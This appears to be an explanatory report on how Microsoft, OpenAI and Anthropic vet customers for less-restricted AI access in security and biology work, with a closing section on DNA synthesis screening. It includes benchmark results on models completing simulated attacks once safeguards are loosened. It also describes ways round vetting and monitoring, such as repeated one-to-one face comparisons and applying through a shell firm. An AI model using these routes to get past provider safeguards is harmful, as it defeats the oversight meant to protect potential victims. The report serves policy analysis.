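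General registration ended in the summer of 2024. On July 21, a Microsoft employee replying to Shitrit's (2024) *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* was still directing applicants to the form. By September 24, another user in the same discussion had quoted new documentation under which all Azure customers were eligible. But in September 2025, Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still required government customers to register every use and choose from a fixed list.

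Microsoft doesn't explain the change in its current rules, but a list of approved uses was likely to suit language models badly. Six categories can cover most commercial reasons to recognize a face. A company might use a general-purpose language model for tasks as different as summarizing contracts and writing software, and under such a list it would have to file a form for each new use.

Microsoft kept registration for some individual models. It required approval for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and, according to Brady (2025), for GPT-5 in September 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft still required registration for an experimental model that operates a computer's mouse and keyboard, even from customers approved for other restricted models. It listed no registration requirement for GPT-5.5, a newer model that could also operate a computer, and only made some customers request capacity. In September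 2026, Microsoft announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model would begin rolling out through a limited access program.

For ordinary use of most models, Microsoft now requires approval from customers who want weaker safeguards. As of June 2026, every customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it, but needs approval to turn the filters partly or completely off. A company that moderates online abuse may need this so that a model can read material the filters would block. Customers need separate approval to change abuse monitoring, the system Microsoft uses to look for misuse. Only managed customers and those in an eligible program can get either approval.

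A hospital or law firm might want to change the monitoring so that Microsoft's staff don't read its prompts. Microsoft warns that without human review its detection of abuse "may be less accurate". To compensate, it relies partly on what customers attest in the application form. According to a forum reply, it asks them to confirm that they have their own measures for responsible use, such as content filters and logs of prompts and answers.

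A customer can apply for both changes, and one that gets both has fewer safeguards and less supervision. Anthropic's program for security work, by contrast, normally requires customers with reduced refusals to let Anthropic keep records. Microsoft's arrangement protects confidential data better, but Microsoft depends more on having chosen the right customers.

### What outsiders can learn about the results

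Microsoft explains its rules in detail, but its policy pages give no figures for applications, approvals or refusals. They also list no audits of customers and no cases in which Microsoft withdrew access because a customer went beyond its approved use. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these pages how often Microsoft refuses applicants or whether it has ever enforced the limits on use.

Microsoft's stated response to misuse is also vague. In a 2023 statement quoted by CIO Dive, Microsoft said that after a confirmed violation on Azure OpenAI it "may ask the developer to take immediate action". This leaves open how Microsoft would confirm a violation and what it would do if the developer ignored the request.

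Microsoft's support forum page *189 questions with Azure Face tags* includes posts from an applicant still waiting after what they called a very long time, an individual developer who had heard nothing, and a company whose details did not match Microsoft's records. One user's app lost access in November 2024, about a year after Microsoft had approved it, and another company was refused when it had to register again. These posts suggest that approval isn't always permanent, although a technical fault could explain the lost access. They can't show how common these problems are, because people whose applications go smoothly have little reason to post.

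### Why a declared use is hard to check

When the attendance software verifies a worker, it sends Microsoft a photo. Microsoft converts the photo into a template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with the worker's stored template. It then returns a score and deletes the photo. Microsoft stores templates under random identifiers, and only the customer's own system needs to connect them to names. This protects the workers' privacy, but it also makes a comparison that records somebody's arrival look much the same to Microsoft as one that checks who attended a union meeting.

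Microsoft could enforce some limits technically, such as by allowing a customer approved for verification to make only one-to-one comparisons and blocking its searches through many faces. But the customer could get around this by comparing one photo with every stored face in turn. For an employer with 300 workers, identifying an unknown person in a photo this way would take up to 300 comparisons.

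Patterns of use could reveal that trick. If 300 workers each clock in and out once, the software should make about 600 comparisons a day, mostly at the start and end of shifts. Several thousand on a Sunday afternoon would be suspicious. But Microsoft would need to know how many workers the customer had and when they worked, and the approved use is much less specific. "Identity verification to grant access to digital or physical services or spaces" covers a bank, an online exam and a factory gate, which all have different patterns of use.

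Microsoft is further removed from the actual use when its customer sells software to others. Microsoft would approve the attendance company, but the hundreds of employers using that company's software would decide whose faces to compare and why, and the attendance company might not know what they decided either.

Without prompts to read, Microsoft would probably have to look for evidence outside its own servers, for example by inspecting the customer's product or asking to see the customer's contracts with employers.

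If Microsoft learns that a customer is doing something other than the declared use, it can still end access for breaking the terms, without having to prove that anyone was harmed. Microsoft has a portal for reporting abuse, but the people best placed to complain are those whose faces the software compares, and they may not know that Microsoft's service is involved.

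## Vetting security researchers

Companies hire people to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. These testers need the same tools as intruders, including working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A passport shows who a tester is, but an access program that lets testers use an AI model to write exploits also has to assess whether the applicant is competent for this work and whether the target's owner has authorized it.

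OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to show how responses varied with the user's level of access. The first was for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which versions are affected. For members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, it wrote the exploit. The second was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused this even for members, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model offered to a smaller group, built the attack tool and tried it on a local practice server.

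The second request gave the website's address, but not who owned it or whether the owner had agreed to a test.

Checking a researcher's competence is useful because a model that writes exploits helps a novice more than an expert who can already write them. Competence is weak evidence of good intentions, though, because skilled attackers have it too. A professional record takes years to build, so a researcher who has one has something to lose by misusing the model.

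### The tiers compared

OpenAI split its program into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August 2026, and Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. The table lists the rules from OpenAI's help page as of November 30, 2026, and from Anthropic's as of December 2.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence required | Permitted work | Models unlocked | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
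| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, businesses, governments | Identity or trust checks; OpenAI may ask about security skills and planned work | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting flaws by urgency, testing patches | Reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | None given |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Business and enterprise organizations | As for Blue, with no published list of proofs | Advanced security assessments, controlled research into flaws | Reduced refusals on the Blue models, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | None given |
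| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of work, attested account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Two days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, for up to 75 users | As for Defense, plus proof of security work and more security controls | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Same as Defense | Two weeks, but currently longer |
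| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet, and the strictest security controls | Authorized attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Same as Defense | None set |

Anthropic offers the same models at every tier and varies only the safeguards. OpenAI varies both, so a security team with Blue access gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

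The companies also differ in how much they tell applicants. In April, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promised clear, objective criteria. But its November help page doesn't specify what evidence is enough for Red. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of evidence for Red Team Access. Forgers can use the list to learn what to fake, but honest firms can also use it to check in advance whether they are likely to qualify.

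### Applying for Red Team Access

Suppose a regional bank has five in-house testers, known as a red team. An administrator of the bank's Anthropic account applies for the whole organization. After the identity and business checks, the bank has to show that it runs a serious security program. Anthropic accepts any one of these:

- the cybersecurity section of the bank's latest annual report
- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers how an organization manages security
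- a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how well security controls worked over a period
- a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, that has run for at least 12 months

The bank then names its testing team and the team's leader, gives the approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show competence, it can point to testers with certifications such as OSCP, which requires a hands-on hacking exam. Published research, conference talks or a redacted report of an internal test would also count. If the bank counts as critical infrastructure, it must also provide its listing in a registry for its sector. Finally, it attests to security controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices.

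A testing firm is vetted differently and normally needs only one credential in its own name. This can be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a role in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. For the CVE role, the firm can either assign catalog entries or have a recent credit for finding a flaw.

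A small firm with none of these must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted statement of work, a redacted test report or a client reference from the last 12 months

One recent CVE credit therefore replaces the whole second list. This favors firms that hunt for new flaws and publish them over firms that test clients' networks under confidentiality agreements, although the testing firms may have more experience with authorized break-ins. AI tools are also making flaws easier to find, so a credit may soon be weaker evidence of skill.

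The registration rule stops people from applying with a newly founded company. An attacker could wait a year or buy an older company, but would still need two certified testers. An honest firm with only one certified tester does not qualify, however skilled that tester is.

An approved testing firm can't use its access for clients until Anthropic separately approves the client service, which takes about another week. If they qualify for Defense Access, both the bank and the firm can use it while they wait for a decision on Red Team Access.

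### What a reviewer can check

Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Even when the evidence is genuine, Anthropic has to take part of the application on trust.

| Item | How a reviewer could check it | What depends on the applicant's word |
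|---|---|---|
| Business registration | Public register | That the firm really does security work |
| Accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE credit | The issuer's public records | That the firm uses its skills only with permission |
| Tester's certification | Certification directory | That the tester works for the applicant |
| Redacted test report | Reading it for signs of real expertise | That the test took place and the client agreed to it |
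| Client reference | Contacting the client | That the client is independent of the firm |
| Advance approval of each test | No direct check when the firm applies | All of it |
| Background checks and company-controlled devices | Usually only an audit would confirm them | All of it, without an audit |

Anthropic's console enforces some account security rules, such as limits on API keys, but it can't confirm that a client has agreed to a test. Approval covers an organization for many future tests, most of them not yet planned, so an approved tester doesn't need new approval from Anthropic to move from a client's network to a stranger's. OpenAI likewise leaves members responsible for staying within the approved scope, and forbids them to test systems without permission.

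Providers could narrow this gap by asking a website's owner to publish a code on the site before an approved tester attacks it. Anthropic already uses a similar check for cloud customers, who run a command to prove that they administer an account. Publishing a code would work less well for a phone app or a piece of malware, which has no single address to post it at. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) mentions defined testing scopes as one possible safeguard when security companies use its models for their clients.

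### Reviews with the US government

Specialized Access covers tests of systems whose failure could endanger lives or disrupt markets, such as flight systems, telecom networks and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most operators need to defend their systems rather than develop the most dangerous attacks on them. Operators who apply must describe the work that Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Glasswing partners move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

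In October, Anthropic said it might refuse an organization access at any tier if the organization's main business isn't cyber defense or if Anthropic can't confirm what the organization does. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force the organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

An honest and skilled firm can therefore fail vetting because of its government's powers or its choice of clients. A foreign grid operator that wants Specialized Access also has to go through a review involving another country's government. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, including some abroad.

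### How much approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of an internal refusal test. OpenAI asked its models for help with advanced attacks, such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and measured how often they responded. It ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level but didn't publish the number of requests.

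Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on whole simulated attacks using CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage operations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each tier's safeguards.

| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no special access | Answered 1.5% of requests |
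| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Answered 2.0% of requests |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Answered 57.3% of requests |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Answered 95.0% of requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no special access | Completed 0 of 50 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Defense Access | Completed 4 of 50 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Red Team Access | Completed 34 of 50 attempts |

The two companies' results aren't comparable, because answering a request is much easier than completing an attack.

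Blue raised OpenAI's figure by only half a percentage point because the test concentrated on requests that GPT-5.6 Sol is trained to refuse. Blue switches off the separate safeguards that screen security requests, but it leaves those trained refusals in place. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, the work OpenAI recommends it for.

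A model that refuses fewer requests isn't always more capable. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. But Sol did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps, and on a test that included report writing, where GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes gave too little detail. A team that rarely runs into refusals may lose little by staying with Blue.

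In Anthropic's test, Red Team Access removed practically all the protection the safeguards provided. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the 68% success rate with this access was effectively the same as the 67.6% Opus 5.5 achieved with no safeguards. For this kind of attack, Anthropic's protection against a malicious Red Team member therefore comes from vetting the organization and monitoring its use.

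With Defense Access, safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempts at some point, but the other four succeeded. Those successes are concerning because Defense Access isn't meant for staging attacks, and an individual can apply for it with an ID, a description of their security work and a promise to secure their account. If real attacks resembled the benchmark, about one attempt in twelve would succeed. The rest would leave blocked requests for Anthropic to investigate, so an attacker couldn't safely keep trying.

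The access tier also affected performance much more than the choice of model did. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, about nine percentage points more than Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Moving Opus from Defense to Red Team Access raised its success rate by 60 points.

### What stays blocked

Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. Help Net Security reports that safeguards under Red Team Access still block the deployment of ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems in real time.

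In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would keep blocking approved members from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. The safeguards also prevented testers with only that level of access from getting help with stealth (staying hidden in a network) and persistence (keeping access to it). Both are standard parts of a realistic break-in test, since a client may want to know whether its staff would notice a careful intruder. OpenAI warns that some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red.

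### The growth of the programs

OpenAI's pilot in February 2026 centered on GPT-5.3-Codex. Some developers had lost access to that model because automated checks flagged their accounts, and they could regain it by joining the pilot. Security researchers who wanted a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only program. *Cyber Safety*, the pilot's developer guide, says OpenAI's goal is for very few users to need to join the pilot.

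In April OpenAI said it planned to expand membership to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber available to the highest. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, and in June it announced a wider, though still limited, release. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, had by then joined a related effort to find and fix flaws.

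In August, OpenAI named 16 companies that could use its security models in their own products and services, including consultancies such as Accenture and security firms such as CrowdStrike. This extends the program to organizations that may never apply for access themselves, because they can hire an approved company to do the work.

Anthropic's verification program originally covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing, which added Mythos to all three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Each organization in the Red Team tier can have up to 75 users, so 100 organizations could bring in up to 7,500 people.

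In August, OpenAI offered Red, one of the strictest tiers, to approved individuals as well as organizations. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply, although some had access as exceptions.

### Refusals after approval

Security professionals complain that models refuse legitimate work. In August, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that even researchers approved to use GPT-5.5-Cyber, then its most permissive security model, had encountered persistent refusals. In OpenAI's test, the model helped with only 57.3% of the advanced requests, even though its users had passed the strictest vetting.

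OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He credited better reasoning, and said fewer unnecessary refusals also helped researchers keep their momentum. SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner, and OpenAI chose which comments to publish.

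During the pilot, OpenAI also planned to reduce the number of people who needed approval. At the time, its checks applied to whole accounts, so a developer could lose access to the model for all work after a few suspicious requests. OpenAI intended to judge individual requests instead in most cases.

Anthropic says members at every tier may still encounter refusals and blocks during permitted work, and that it is refining its safeguards to reduce these errors. Its test found no blocks in 50 Red Team attempts, but such errors could still occur. Even if safeguards wrongly blocked one attempt in 20, 50 attempts would produce no blocks about 8% of the time. The test also repeated the same ten challenges, which can't represent all the work that testers do.

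Some refusals after approval result from how the account is set up. Both companies require most business customers to switch on the access after approval, and a member who uses the wrong workspace gets the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI's coding app has a separate switch that is off by default. Anthropic counts every administrator of an API account toward the Red Team limit of 75 users, and exceeding the limit cuts off all the organization's workspaces. An organization with 70 testers and six administrators who don't test would lose access for everyone until it removed one person.

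OpenAI asks members who get an unexpected refusal to send the exact message, the model, the time and a short redacted description of the task. This helps its staff investigate, but a tester in the middle of a client's assessment may not be able to wait for an answer.

### Evidence that the access helps defenders

The largest figures for flaws found come from Anthropic. According to Help Net Security, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity.

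According to ETV Bharat, the survey data came from 33 reports, and organizations classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but it extrapolated this from partners that may not be typical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, or about 7% of the number of flaws found. The share of flaws fixed could be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and some partners may not have reported their patches.

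None of this evidence is independent, and it concerns partners Anthropic chose, not applicants who passed the newer vetting process. OpenAI has one result that an outside company confirmed. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code, and Google fixed the vulnerability they reported. This shows the model can find serious flaws in well-defended software, but OpenAI's own staff were using it.

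The backlog of applications for Red Team Access could allow a better test of whether access helps firms fix serious flaws. Similar firms that applied in the same week may get their decisions weeks apart, so a researcher could compare how many flaws they fixed while some had access and others were still waiting. If the firms with access fixed more, and Anthropic hadn't put the strongest applicants first, that would be reasonable evidence that access helped.

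Leaks to attackers are harder to measure, because investigators can't tell from a stolen exploit which model wrote it. In April, outsiders used Mythos without authorization through an Anthropic contractor, which shows that people can reach a restricted model without deceiving a reviewer. An auditor could test the reviewers by adapting the shell-company experiment on banks. The auditor would apply as a small security-testing firm with a year-old registration and two certified testers but no real clients.

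## Vetting biology researchers

Biologists who want fewer refusals from a model usually need an institution's backing, whereas security testers can support an application with their own certifications and the vulnerabilities they have published. Providers ask what the institution does, how it supervises risky research and what the project is for, then rely on the institution to pick trustworthy users.

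They do this partly because intent is harder to judge from a request in biology than in security. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Somebody preparing a weapon could ask for the same help. In security, a reviewer can ask a system's owner whether a test is authorized, but most biology projects have no such client. When an agent attacks a website, its commands also appear in the provider's records, but the provider may never learn what happens when a scientist uses the model's advice in a laboratory.

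Colleagues at the institution know more about what happens there. Many institutions have a biosafety committee that reviews risky experiments before they begin, and managers know which projects have funding. But the committees mainly review laboratory work, so a purely computational project may never reach them. Colleagues also don't normally read each other's prompts.

### What OpenAI asks of institutions

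OpenAI runs separate schemes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* (version of September 1, 2026) covers the general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The contract permits only the activities described in the approved application, such as vaccine development, public health work or supervised teaching.

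The institution must also attest on the form that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. It must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

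That liability gives a university a financial reason to supervise its scientists, which a terms-of-service checkbox doesn't. But no university could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and a cautious legal department might refuse to sign for a project that carries almost no risk.

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to business customers in the United States in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model became available to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. These organizations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

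OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers the program had by late November. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. A US university lab can apply through its principal investigator, the scientist who leads it, even if the university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI. Approval doesn't extend to everyone with a university email address, so other labs there need their own approval. Both tiers cover only internal work, so a customer can't build the model into a product for outsiders.

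Much depends on vetting customers correctly before giving them access. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the primary safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But when OpenAI released the model in June, it did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them. It looked for misuse with classifiers, account signals and, in some cases, specialist reviewers. If an approved user disguises a harmful request as ordinary research, OpenAI may therefore discover the misuse and revoke access only after the user has the answer.

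Vetted customers get a somewhat more capable model as well as fewer refusals. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory problems, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for the general GPT-5.5. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology. Narrowing a specialist model's training in this way also helps protect against misuse by vetted customers, but it makes the model less useful to virologists.

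OpenAI has a separate pathway for government work on biosecurity and public health. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also offers free use of the model for defensive projects, such as tracking outbreaks and developing countermeasures.

### Anthropic's move from blocking to vetting

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic narrowed the classifier on August 7, but it continued to divert dual-use requests, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

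When Anthropic first set out its stricter safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, it already exempted some users from the classifiers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default. It exempts some security customers, but its page on Mythos 5.2 mentions no exemption for life scientists. The retention requirement could deter a drug company that wants to protect unpublished molecules. Anthropic plans to offer a monitoring system that uses records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

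| Program and date of rules | Who can get access | What approval unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI, September 1, 2026) | Organizations whose mission fits the research | General OpenAI models for biology work | Only the activities in the approved application |
| Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI, November 28, 2026) | Approved organizations | The existing Rosalind 5.5 model | Internal work only; stricter monitoring than Research |
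| Rosalind Research (OpenAI, November 28, 2026) | Organizations that pass a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Internal work only |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic, November 17, 2026) | Vetted life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards | Data retention for Mythos by default |

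Anthropic's AI for Science program gives researchers free credits, but in January 2026 Anthropic said that recipients got no exemption from its usage policy and no access to non-public models.

### How much the restricted help is worth to an attacker

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. In it, 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people. The trial showed no sign that AI helped people finish, but with so few successes, it probably could not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

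Anthropic had found a similar result in 2024. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), the company gave some participants Claude and others only the internet, then had them carry out basic biology procedures. It found no evidence that Claude improved their performance. In a later test, participants only had to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, and had up to two days to do it. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer important errors. Anthropic then turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training.

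Tests based on written plans may well produce different results for the same model than tests based on finished experiments, because a chatbot can correct a written mistake in seconds but can't supply the hand skills that come from months in a laboratory.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", or make them significantly more capable. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

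This is consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues studied whether people could complete a physical procedure with models about a year older than Mythos 5, and nearly all of them failed, with or without AI. A well-resourced group can hire experienced laboratory staff and buy equipment, so the problems that stop a beginner need not stop it. It may still lack the answer to a difficult design question, which a stronger model might provide. The trial didn't measure how much Mythos 5 would help such a group, and Anthropic's statement doesn't establish that a beginner could now succeed. Anthropic's evidence is also less direct, because it comes from assessments of the model's capabilities and not from observing a hostile group use it.

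Requiring applicants to have an institutional affiliation is a good way to exclude unaffiliated beginners, for whom the trial found no clear benefit. It is much weaker against a state program, which can supply qualified scientists, a registered institute and a plausible vaccine project. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. For the most capable models, reviewers therefore need to ask who controls an applicant's institute.

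An honest institution can also employ a dangerous scientist. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI* says Anthropic's findings met some skepticism. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so the findings don't prove that there were several weapons plots. They show that Anthropic regarded some people with scientific training as a risk, and a letter from an employer would not have settled that concern.

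### Scientists' complaints and the replies

Researchers object that the safeguards block the people most likely to use these models to develop treatments. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5, which Anthropic had promoted for its skill at drug discovery, would divert biology and chemistry questions to an older model. OpenAI acknowledged in July that standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, on its help page for the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is limited to selected institutions.

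In Anthropic's own testing, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model after the August update. But this is an average across Anthropic's products, and the update was aimed at everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Students may therefore hardly notice the safeguards any longer, while virologists may find nearly as many requests diverted as before.

In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that OpenAI's model correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models in the same test refused more than 90%. So a general model that rarely fails ordinary users can still answer about a third of the prompts it should refuse. These figures don't cover the dual-use prompts that fall between safe and high-risk, which professional researchers care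 about most.

Anthropic replies that without broad blocking, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. It accepted many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable case for a temporary measure, but the delay fell almost entirely on biologists. On August 18, ten weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described an access program for scientists as a priority for the future. Nine days later, *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers, which are welcome but don't help biologists whose questions the model won't answer.

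An access program mostly resolves the objection for people who can get into it, but it does less for a good scientist who is between jobs or at a small institute without a compliance office. Providers could let a recognized laboratory sponsor such a person for one named project, with an end date and someone at the laboratory responsible for the work.

### Specialized models that anyone can download

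Biosecurity experts worry about specialized biological models as well as chatbots. These models work directly with genetic sequences or protein structures, and some can propose new ones. Park, writing on the news site Forkast, reports that researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published a paper in August 2026 showing that their Evo models could design functional viral genomes. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the result shows that a specialized model can design a whole working biological system.

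NTI proposes tiered, managed access for such tools. It argues that this would reduce illegitimate use and give developers a basis for overseeing what users do with a tool. Feldman and colleagues' proposal that institutions should vouch for their scientists would fit into the stricter tiers.

Managed access comes too late for the many biological models that are already public. Anyone can download Evo 2, for example. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. This limits the model's capabilities and doesn't require vetting users, but anyone with suitable data can train it further.

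Free tools also limit what restricting access to a general model can achieve. OpenAI tested whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could design DNA sequences better than a simple, freely available method. The model fell well short of the threshold for concern, which was winning 80% of the comparisons. For that task, denying someone GPT-Rosalind would withhold little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Restricting a general model still has some value, because the model may help a less experienced person choose among specialized tools and interpret their output.

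Managed access makes more sense for models that developers haven't yet published. Many of those developers are university groups with no staff to check passports or investigate institutions, and scientific norms encourage them to share their code. A shared vetting service could spare each group from building its own program, and scientists from applying to each one separately. For models already in circulation, the remaining controls are outside the software. A design has no physical effect until somebody makes the DNA, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer.

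## What DNA synthesis screening shows

Biologists who need a gene usually send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Most orders are for medicine, diagnostics or industry. But in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) warn that a malicious customer could use synthetic DNA to create a dangerous pathogen without a live sample. Careful companies therefore check both the order and the customer.

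### The two checks

Sequence screening compares an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so the software compares proteins as well as DNA letters, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. Biologists call a worrying match a sequence of concern. Vaccine developers need such sequences too, so screeners can infer little about a customer's intent from a match.

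Customer screening covers who is buying and why. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes checking customers' identity and basic legitimacy when they open an account, checking the shipping and payment details with each order, and looking more closely at the customer and the purpose if the software raises an alert.

DNA synthesis screening rarely raises alerts. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), Baum, Berlips and colleagues ran SecureDNA, their free screening system, on real orders for more than 150,000 pieces of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. About 96% matched nothing on its lists, and SecureDNA denied 0.41%.

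### From alert to decision

Most companies that screen follow a voluntary protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compare its current version, 3.0 from 2024, with US, UK and international guidance. Suppose a university scientist orders part of a toxin gene to develop an antidote, and the software flags it. The company already has the scientist's name, employer and contact details, and has checked sanctions lists. It then proceeds roughly as follows:

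1. A member of staff examines the match. *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with DNA companies and others involved, found that human review normally comes first.
2. The company verifies the scientist's identity more thoroughly, using a government ID.
3. It confirms that the university is genuine and that its work relates to the life sciences.
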